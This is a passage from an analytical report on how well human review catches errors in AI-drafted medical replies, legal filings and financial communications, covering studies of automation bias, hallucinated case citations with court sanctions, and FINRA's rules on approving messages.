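Part of the explanation is automation bias, which grows as people use a tool that works. The experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with false AI suggestions recreated this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A clinic's reviewers may see hundreds of sound drafts before the first dangerous one. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, confident prose strengthens the bias, though it found no study that had tested this directly.

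A physician who starts from a draft about stomach viruses is also more likely to ask whether the draft is accurate, which it may well be, than to ask what could be making this child vomit, as they would have to without a draft. AHRQ calls this difficulty in thinking beyond a plausible first answer "functional fixedness". It also warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians examine a draft less thoroughly because it agrees with what they already suspected.

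Forming an opinion first does not reliably protect clinicians from AI errors. The physicians in Chanda's study who gave up the right answer had already written it down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which requiring physicians to make an independent assessment did not improve their oversight.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because nothing on the page points to them. A reviewer has to know what a complete answer would contain and compare the draft with that. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of physicians, most of them specialists, rated thousands of possible actions by how much good or harm they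 would do. Following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

Clinicians can also cause the AI's errors. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez and colleagues gave models 61 published hospital cases and notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed poor next steps. Of the 21 model configurations, 14 became significantly less likely to list the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o's rate fell by about 30 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

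Some of the imaginary clinician's proposals could have killed the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11%. Good input, by contrast, raised the rate of correct diagnoses by 20 percentage points on average, partly because the models copied it.

Mistakes in the patient's record can get through sign-off. If a physician entered a wrong diagnosis in the chart and the model reads that chart, its draft may repeat the diagnosis. The draft then looks like a second opinion that agrees with the first, which gives the physician less reason to question it.

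### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence or rare-target effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

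Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than radiologists had missed in routine work. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this low-prevalence effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

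*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before raising the alarm. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, grows so reluctant to object after months of sound drafts that her false alarms fall to 1%. If her d′, the measure used for testing reviewers, stays the same, she now catches only 25% of errors.

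Models make fewer errors as they improve. The table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 drafts from a very poor model and 1,000 from a much better one.

| Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Share missed | Errors sent to patients | Errors caught | Drafts read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 | about 2 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | about 143 |

Patients are much safer with the better model, even though its reviewer misses a larger share of the errors. But the clinic now pays for 143 readings to stop one error. For this reason, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking AI output can become more expensive as the AI becomes more accurate. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

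Those experiments used images, and finding a tumour on a scan is a different task from noticing that a reply lacks a question about pregnancy, so the size of the effect could be quite different in written drafts. Biro and colleagues nevertheless suspected a similar effect in their simulation, where the physicians may have relaxed because most of the drafts were sound. If they were right, a clinic where one draft in 100 is faulty should expect its physicians to catch less than a third of the faulty drafts, unless they have some advantage that physicians lacked in the simulation.

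### The case for clinicians' review

Clinicians may well have an advantage in catching errors when the advice is for their own patients. A physician who has treated a patient for ten years may know which medicines she stops taking without telling anyone, and can call her to check, neither of which is possible when the patient is fictitious.

Clinicians in real clinics also seem more selective than those in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. A physician who ignores a bad draft and writes her own reply has in effect rejected it. The edits are weaker evidence, because many physicians in the simulation edited a faulty draft without removing the fault.

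Human checking works very well under some conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the text. That is far better than the result in the portal simulation, and the rare-target effect may help to explain the difference. Errors were so common that reviewers were unlikely to grow complacent, and misheard words are often easy to spot because they look like nonsense.

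AI drafts should also be compared with what clinicians write on their own, which is far from perfect. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports from routine practice, and omissions were again the most common kind. An AI draft can remind a tired physician of something she would have left out. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write treatment plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they chose. The plans were better when AI was allowed.

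The same study gives some support to a more radical view, argued by Emanuel and colleagues in *JAMA*, that a physician's supervision may make a good model's advice worse. The physicians often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and they scored lower with its help than many AI systems did alone. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises the evidence in the *JAMA* article, which includes an analysis of 106 experiments. In that analysis, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Two of the four *JAMA* authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and nearly all of their data come from written cases or simulations.

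Sign-off could still be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, because a reviewer who makes many good plans slightly worse may also stop the one reply in 1,000 that would have killed somebody. Trials as small as g-AMIE's can't measure how often reviewers stop such replies. This is a reason for clinics to tell reviewers to correct dangerous faults and otherwise leave good drafts alone.

### What sign-off stops well and badly

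Sign-off works best on errors that contradict something the clinician already knows or can see. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe in a cardiology clinic that transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care. The scribe also advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy after the patient mentioned having had cancer. The cardiologists caught both errors. At UC Davis, a draft listed an anxiety medicine as the patient's when it was the spouse's, and the physician knew from having been in the room that this was wrong.

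Lists of errors that clinicians caught don't show how many similar ones they missed, so they are weaker evidence than a catch rate. An error also has to look wrong for a clinician to catch it. A cardiologist will notice "plant care" in a list of medicines, but at least 13 of Biro's 20 physicians missed a misspelt drug name, perhaps because it still looked like the name of a drug.

Reviewers catch wrong context most easily when they have met the patient. A clinic loses much of this advantage if it sends drafts to a central pool of reviewers to keep the queue short. Those reviewers have only a minute or two to find in the chart what the patient's own doctor remembers.

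Omissions, outdated guidance and plausible but wrong details get through much more easily. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study in ophthalmology, gives the example of a draft that recommends a check-up every six months for a patient with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. That sounds reasonable, but the interval should be three months if the patient does not follow the treatment reliably. The paper also raises the concern that drafts may include advice that was once well supported but is now obsolete. It presents these as risks to investigate and does not estimate how common they are, though the outdated vaccination advice in Biro's simulation shows that physicians can miss this kind of error.

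Outdated guidance is particularly hard to catch because the reviewer's knowledge may be out of date in the same way as the model's. A draft based on an old vaccination schedule will look right to a physician who learned that schedule, and spending more time on the draft won't help unless she looks up the current one. A second physician who trained in the same years may make the same mistake. Omissions can at least come to light later, when someone reads the patient's chart, but by then a child with ketoacidosis may be in intensive care.

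The draft reply's false claim about verapamil and Paxlovid is a plausible detail of this kind. Nothing in the patient's message contradicts it, and her chart shows that she takes verapamil, as the draft assumes.

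## Legal work: sign-off before filing and what it lets through

A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court must sign it, so litigation required sign-off long before language models existed. Unlike a doctor's message to a patient, the signed document then goes to an opponent who wants to find fault with it.

### What the signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer on the case to sign every pleading, motion and other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. Under the text in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer certifies, to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", that the filing has no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it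 supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have a basis in evidence.

A lawyer who reads a case carefully and misjudges it may still have made a reasonable inquiry, but that defence hardly works for a case that does not exist, because any inquiry would have exposed it. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that, at a minimum, no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". This is stricter than California's "read and reviewed" test for messages to patients, because the lawyer must read the cited source as well as the draft. But lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means, as Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

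The American Bar Association applied its model ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists competence, confidentiality, candour towards the court and supervision of other people's work among the duties the opinion covers. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and a firm's managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI. The opinion sets no number of citations to check, as the legal-data company Vaquill AI points out, so each firm has to design its own check. Some states are making the duty more explicit. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals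 in California and Texas.

English courts reach a similar result through lawyers' professional duties. In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered two cases in which lawyers had cited fictitious authorities. It held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. The court decided against contempt proceedings, but it told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands these duties. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) adds that judges in future hearings of this kind can be expected to ask whether those leaders had taken such measures.

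### Counting the failures

The best-known early failure is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Two New York lawyers opposing an airline's motion cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

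Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, records that case and later ones like it in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

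Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill AI counted in October 2026, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their firms.

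Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These shares cover only errors that somebody noticed. Invented cases are the easiest kind of error to prove, so they probably make up a smaller share of all errors in court papers.

The total is also only a minimum. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI Hallucinations* (2026) notes that many fakes go unspotted, that judges leave many others out of their decisions, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. The database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble.

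The count may have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the drop largely to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the drop could come from delays in finding and reporting recent decisions.

Older evidence suggests otherwise. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. That model is now a year old, so Charlotin may well be right about its successors. But fewer invented cases would not mean fewer errors of every kind. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, another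 federal appeals court, remarked that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

### Firms that had a policy

Sullivan & Cromwell, a Wall Street firm with more than 900 lawyers, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). The firm's rules required its lawyers to verify AI output rigorously. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who apologised to the judge, admitted that the drafters had not followed those rules and that a second review of the citations had also missed the errors. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found them, according to CNA's *Sullivan & Cromwell law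 firm apologizes for AI 'hallucinations' in court filing*. Dietderich learned of the errors a week after the filing (Above the Law, 2026). The firm has not publicly explained why the second review failed.

The reasons are clearer in *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case in Kansas. Sandeep Seth, one of Lexos's lawyers, put unverified ChatGPT output into briefs that the team filed on 7 July 2025. He later explained that two dying relatives had taken up most of his attention. His co-signers, including lawyers from a firm that bans AI in drafting briefs, did not know he had used it and did not check his citations. The firm's ban did not keep out text that came from another firm. Overstock's reply brief alerted the court, according to Bar and Bench. On 2 February 2026 the judge held that all five signers had breached Rule 11, and she fined four of them a total of $12,000. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned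 Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* quotes her finding that each had a "nondelegable duty" to look into the authorities before signing.

A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer assumes that the other has checked the cited cases. In an Illinois case, a partner used ChatGPT for part of a post-trial brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but none of them read the cited cases, and the lead lawyer did not regard checking them as part of his final read. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the firm's policy was that whoever used AI should review its output "meticulously". The opposing lawyers found an invented case when they answered the brief, and later identified 14 places where cited cases did not support the brief's claims. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

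In a Louisiana case, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. Approval should therefore lapse whenever a person or a model changes the text.

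More AI review does not replace reading the citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client after he kept filing false citations despite warnings.

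### The opponent as auditor

Opposing lawyers and judges check briefs after filing, without any firm having to organise it. The opposing lawyer must write a reply, has access to the same case law and has a good reason to discredit the brief. In *Flycatcher*, the judge also ordered the offending lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem. Few auditors of a clinic's chatbot have such incentives, and auditors usually read only a sample of its answers.

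Opponents sometimes miss errors in a filing. In a New York appeal discussed in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the judges noticed at least three apparently fictitious cases and ten that misrepresented the law, then asked the other side's lawyer why he had not raised them. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which both sides had cited cases that did not exist. Two federal judges have also issued faulty rulings after failing to verify AI output. Opponents are probably least likely to catch errors when they have no lawyer, since people without one rarely have a subscription to a legal database.

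It also burdens the people who do the checking. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a federal judge in Texas complained of having "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In the earlier cost model, a firm that skips sign-off saves the review cost, *c*, and shifts it to its opponent and the court. Fines and fee awards return some of that cost to the firm, but only when someone catches the error.

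Catching an error after filing helps more in some cases than in others. Sullivan & Cromwell filed a corrected motion within days, whereas Flycatcher's opponent lost the case. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers lose their credibility over the fakes but still win because they were right on the merits.

### Contracts, wills and private advice

Most legal work never reaches a court, and nobody reads it to discredit it. For example, a woman in England might ask her solicitor's chatbot whether her daughter, who is to inherit the house, can witness the will, and be told yes. If she does, the will is still valid, but English law generally voids a gift to a witness, so the daughter loses the house unless another rule or an agreement lets her inherit it. The error may go unnoticed for thirty years, until the mother has died and can no longer make a new will.

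The other side's lawyer also reads a contract, but looks for terms that hurt their own client. If the model leaves out a cap on the liability of the firm's client, that lawyer has every reason to keep quiet, and the omission surfaces only if there is a dispute. Errors in private advice can be even harder to trace. If a worker gets incorrect advice from a model that she has no claim for unpaid wages, she will probably never file one, so no opponent or judge will see the error and it will not appear in Charlotin's database.

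For this kind of work, a low number of known errors is therefore poor evidence of quality. A firm that wants to evaluate its advice after release has to provide the scrutiny that an opponent otherwise would, for example by having a lawyer from another team reread a random sample of files and look for ways to attack them. It should do this while the client can still sign a new document. The argument for sign-off is much stronger for wills, where finding an error late is usually useless, than for a routine motion that three other lawyers and a judge will read.

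### Matching the check to the error

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* separates errors that a database lookup can find from those that can be found only with the text of the decision. The first two rows below follow that division. Checking citations cannot confirm or rule out the errors in the other rows.

| Error | What finds it | Can it be repaired after filing? |
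|---|---|---|
| Invented case, or a real reference under the wrong name | Database lookup | Usually, at a cost in money and credibility |
| False quotation, wrong page or misdescribed ruling | Reading the decision | Usually, unless the court has already relied on it |
| Missed authority or wrong strategy | Expert judgement about the whole case | Sometimes, if there is still time to argue the point |
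| Missed deadline | Checking the court papers and rules before the date | Often not |

Looking up citations takes so little time that a firm has no good excuse for not doing it, but reading the cases takes far longer. The Illinois brief cited 58 cases, and at an assumed 15 minutes each, a reviewer would need 14.5 hours. This is one reason a partner might skip the reading and hope that a colleague has done it.

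Software can take over part of the reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had decided, and had AI agents search for the errors. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of them, including 95% of the false quotations and 83% of the misdescribed rulings. It found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. About 59% of its warnings were wrong, compared with 24% for Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which found only 63% of the errors. Newer models may do better, but errors are rarer in ordinary briefs than in this test, so a larger share of warnings would be false.

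Even a database lookup can make a real case look fake. CourtListener, a free database of American decisions, returned nothing for 132 of the genuine citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of these, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A missing result is a reason to check other sources before accusing anyone of making up a case.

Checking citations won't reveal a missed authority, because the answer never cites it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant (2026)* argues that evaluators should ask whether an authority supports the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case, and should count relevant authorities that the answer left out. This requires someone who knows the field, and LLM judges do poorly on legal reasoning, as a later section explains. The reviewer also needs to know the client's facts, because a brief can cite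 real cases accurately and still pursue a claim that the client should have settled.

Deadlines need a check that does not depend on reading the draft. A model told one tenant she had 20 days when she had 5. A reviewer who verified every case in the answer would have missed that error, which was the only one that mattered.

### A city chatbot with nobody in between

In 2023 New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to answer questions from business owners. It replied directly, without a lawyer's sign-off. Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it and published their results in March 2024. According to VICE, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy for people on low incomes. Wilkins's *Fight City Hall* recounts that it also told employers they could take a share of workers'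 tips and said a shop could refuse cash, despite a 2020 law against cashless stores.

The city kept the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams said he had told his team to fix the problems, and the city added a more prominent warning to the site not to treat the answers as legal advice. A week after the first report, THE CITY (2024) found that the chatbot was still encouraging illegal behaviour. In December 2025 an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025) again found inaccurate information and inconsistent responses.

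A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office in January 2026 and decided to end the service, citing its cost of about half a million dollars as an example of wasteful spending. At the end of that month his office had no date for taking it down, according to The Markup (2026). The city had evidence of unlawful advice for about 22 months before it decided to close the chatbot, and it did so largely to save money. The journalists had detected the problem well, but the city had no rule that a confirmed error this serious would suspend the service, or at least its answers on housing and wages, until someone fixed it. A warning to double-check everything left the checking to shopkeepers who had used the chatbot because they did not know the law.

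### People who would otherwise get no advice

Closing such a service has drawbacks too, and so does requiring a lawyer to approve every answer. Many people in court cannot pay for a lawyer. If a lawyer has to review each answer, a free service will answer fewer questions, and the people it turns away may miss a hearing or give up a good claim. On this argument, an AI's advice should be compared with what they would have managed alone. Courts have some sympathy with this argument. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York court that credited generative AI with promoting access to justice and saving costs, but warned that unchecked results can waste countless hours of opponents' and judges' time.

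A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Let *V* be the value of a right answer to someone who would otherwise get none, and let *H* now be the extra loss a wrong answer causes compared with no answer. With *p* as the error rate, as before, releasing unreviewed answers beats refusing to answer when:

p < V ÷ (V + H)

To use invented amounts, if a right answer is worth $3,000 and a wrong one does $3,000 of extra harm, a model that is wrong 40% of the time is still better than no answer. If the extra harm is $15,000, the model has to be wrong less than 17% of the time. The tenant might have read the five-day limit on her court papers if a chatbot had not told her it was 20 days, and in that case she lost her home because of the wrong answer.

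Part of the reply to the access argument is that *p* is likely to be higher for the people the argument is meant to help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers often describe their problems in everyday terms or start from popular misconceptions, and that a model may accept the mistaken premise and build on it. A lawyer would ask a different question. People without lawyers also have difficulty checking the result, because commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single search. Liu and colleagues warn that heavier fines without better tools could drive these people away from AI, leaving its benefits to those who already have lawyers.

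Charlotin's figures cannot settle the matter because they include people who filed invented cases but not people who, without help, filed nothing and lost by default. Most people in the database represented themselves, but this does not prove that they make more errors than lawyers, since nobody has counted how many people in each group used AI.

Unreviewed answers are easiest to justify for general information, such as what a small-claims court does or which form starts a claim, which Anthropic's rule also exempts. A legal-aid service with few lawyers should have them review deadlines and documents that someone is about to file, where unreviewed answers are hardest to justify. Courts could help with the easiest check, which is whether a cited case exists. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one tribunal there described this check as "a simple search". An American court could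 run that search for people without lawyers when they file, and ask them to explain any citation it cannot find before the other side has to respond.

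## Financial advice: approval before use or surveillance afterwards

Opposing counsel has good reason to challenge a lawyer's brief, but no one has that role when a brokerage writes to its customers. US rules therefore make the brokerage check its own messages, and they already require approval before use for some and surveillance afterwards for others. FINRA, the industry body that regulates US broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients), decides which check applies mainly based on the number of readers.

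### Twenty-five readers in thirty days

FINRA's Rule 2210 sorts written messages into three categories. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) describes these categories and proposes changing how firms check the messages.

| Category | Readers | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves it before use |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm's own risk-based review, often after sending |
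| Institutional communication | Institutions only | The firm's own review procedures |

A principal is a supervisor who has qualified and registered for that role. A firm may make an exception to the approval requirement and treat a message like correspondence if it is posted in an interactive online forum, or if it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. Every message, however few people read it, must be fair and balanced and free of false, exaggerated or misleading claims.

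Rule 3110, the general supervision rule, governs the review of correspondence. A firm can decide how much to read based on risk, but its records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it, an exclusion that California's law on AI messages to patients lacks.

Under FINRA's guidance, a chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three categories of communication. An answer written for one customer looks like correspondence, so the firm may let the chatbot send it and review some of the conversations later. But if the chatbot gives the same recommendation to a 26th customer within 30 days, the text has arguably become a retail communication, which a principal should have approved before the first customer saw it, even though nobody could have known then how many customers would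 receive it. It is also unclear whether rewording the answer each time makes it a new message. FINRA accepts that firms find the approval requirement hard to apply to AI-written text, partly because the requirement depends on how many people receive the text.

Rule 2210 reserves its stricter check for messages with many readers, while Anthropic's usage policy reserves its review for recommendations to an individual. A brokerage that used Claude to recommend particular funds to individual customers would have to approve every recommendation before sending it, even where FINRA would allow review afterwards. Later review made more sense when a licensed representative wrote the letter, because someone qualified had already thought about that customer. When a chatbot writes it, the first qualified person to see the advice may be the one who reviews it after it has been sent.

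FINRA has not relaxed these duties for AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, it described its rules as technologically neutral and reminded firms to tailor their supervision to their business. A firm is responsible for its messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. FINRA gave more practical guidance in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*, advises firms to test their AI tools regularly, monitor both prompts and outputs, and keep chatbot conversations for the period required for their category. In the oversight report, FINRA also suggests recording which version of the model produced an output and having people check outputs for errors and bias. These are forms of human review of the system, and a firm could carry them all out without approving any answers in advance.

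### The proposal of July 2026

On 9 July 2026 FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal to approve every retail communication before use. Each firm would instead write procedures, suited to its business, size and structure, specifying which categories still need approval. A firm could still require prior approval for everything. Research reports for retail investors would need prior approval in any case.

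In writing its procedures, a firm would have to consider at least these factors:

- how complex the product is, and how familiar the firm or its representative is with it
- the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message, including people paid to contribute to it or endorse it
- whether it recommends an investment or promotes a product or service
- whether that product comes from an affiliate or another third party
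- whether the message appears tailored to a particular audience or person
- whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons
- the medium and the method of distribution
- any history of problems with the communications of the firm or its staff

FINRA does not weight these factors, and no combination of them would automatically require approval. A chatbot that recommends complex products to individuals would look risky on several of them, but the firm would still decide what to do about it. The second factor is hard to apply to AI because a language model has no qualifications. FINRA suggests that firms may consider the experience of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. ICFDT, a body that issues professional credentials, commented only on this factor. It supports the change and acknowledges that a rule giving weight to credentials would benefit it.

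A firm that releases some messages without prior approval would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also need surveillance to check that staff follow the procedures, and would have to act when they don't and keep evidence of all this for FINRA to inspect. The standards for content would not change. As Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review* points out, the firm would get no safe harbour, or protection from penalties, for a misleading message that it had judged too low-risk to read.

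FINRA proposed the change mainly because AI can write messages faster than principals can approve them, and because it has become hard on social media to distinguish fixed posts, which need approval, from live exchanges, which don't. Some commenters in earlier rounds had also complained that compulsory approval by a principal does not fit with using AI to review messages. FINRA is willing to let firms use generative AI in their supervisory systems if they vet, test and monitor it. Under the proposal, software might therefore clear a low-risk advertisement that no principal reads.

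Comments closed on 11 September 2026. FINRA would still have to file a rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and win its approval, so for now a principal must continue to approve most retail communications before use. The SEC gave notice of a separate amendment to Rule 2210 in February 2026 and, according to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), approved it on 15 October. At that pace, a proposal filed in December 2026 would be approved in about August 2027.

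FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wanted accountable people at each firm to look at the results.

### What a principal's approval lets through

FINRA's notice includes figures that bear on how well approval works, although FINRA published them for another purpose. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, some before use and most within ten business days afterwards, and a principal must approve each one before it is filed. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications filed after use and found 10% of them noncompliant.

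So about 17,000 messages reached the public with a fault that a principal had missed or accepted. Some of the faults were technical, and FINRA does not say how many could have cost an investor money. No one knows how many faults principals removed before filing, so we can't tell what share they caught. One in ten is still a poor result for material that a qualified person had approved knowing the regulator would read it.

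Of the 4,501 communications filed before use, 24% were noncompliant. More than four-fifths of the noncompliant ones came from firms in their first year, which have to file in advance and had 889 of their 1,295 filings (69%) found noncompliant. The overall rate therefore doesn't show that advance filing makes messages worse. Principals had approved the new firms' filings too. Presumably many of these principals did not yet know how FINRA applies its rules, in which case their approval provides little assurance until they have had some feedback. FINRA would keep advance filing for new firms but start the one-year period at the first filing, because many firms now let months of it pass before they file anything.

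FINRA would move its own check from before use to afterwards for one other group, fund advertisements with performance rankings or comparisons that the fund company published itself. Staff found 176 of 1,315 noncompliant, or 13%. If a firm took the full ten business days to file, and FINRA's review took the 2025 average of 15 more, a misleading advertisement would circulate for five weeks before FINRA objected. FINRA concedes that investors could act on false information in the meantime but considers the risk low. That argument is reasonable for 1,315 advertisements in three years but would be a bad one for a chatbot, which can send that many recommendations in a morning.

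### The comment letters

Mannello, a senior advertising supervisor at the broker-dealer Osaic, writes in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that, in his experience, the current rule often demands the same level of review for messages with very different risks. He would keep reviewers for recommendations, performance figures, complex products and promotional claims. He gives no numbers, and people who review advertisements for a living have an interest in reading fewer harmless ones. But the rare-target effect is a reason to think that reviewers would miss a smaller share of faults if they read fewer harmless messages.

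A commenter who works on the risks of financial models thought FINRA was debating the wrong question, and that firms should supervise the model itself. The commenter considered reviewing a message a reasonable control when a person wrote it, but called reviewing any one message "theater" once a model has generated ten thousand. The commenter proposed testing before launch whether the model makes claims that Rule 2210 prohibits, then monitoring live output for the same faults, with set thresholds for escalation. Someone independent of the sales desk would assess the results, and people would still read the high-risk messages.

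The commenter is right that if each error is a separate accident, a firm learns almost nothing about the other 9,999 messages by checking one. But when errors share a cause, one careful reading can expose thousands of them. Someone who reads 300 messages at random has a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 1% of all messages. "Theater" also hardly describes checking the one message a customer receives about what to do with her retirement savings.

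Firms that would welcome the new freedom don't know what FINRA would accept as adequate review. According to one letter, a firm can retain every podcast, video and AI-written post without reviewing any of them. It is unclear whether the firm must then look at each item to decide how risky it is, or can rely on a documented sampling method. Risk-based review is difficult because somebody may have to read a message to decide whether it needs review. A firm can avoid part of this problem by using software to sort messages by features it can detect without judging the advice, such as the name of a product, a percentage return, or the tool that wrote the text.

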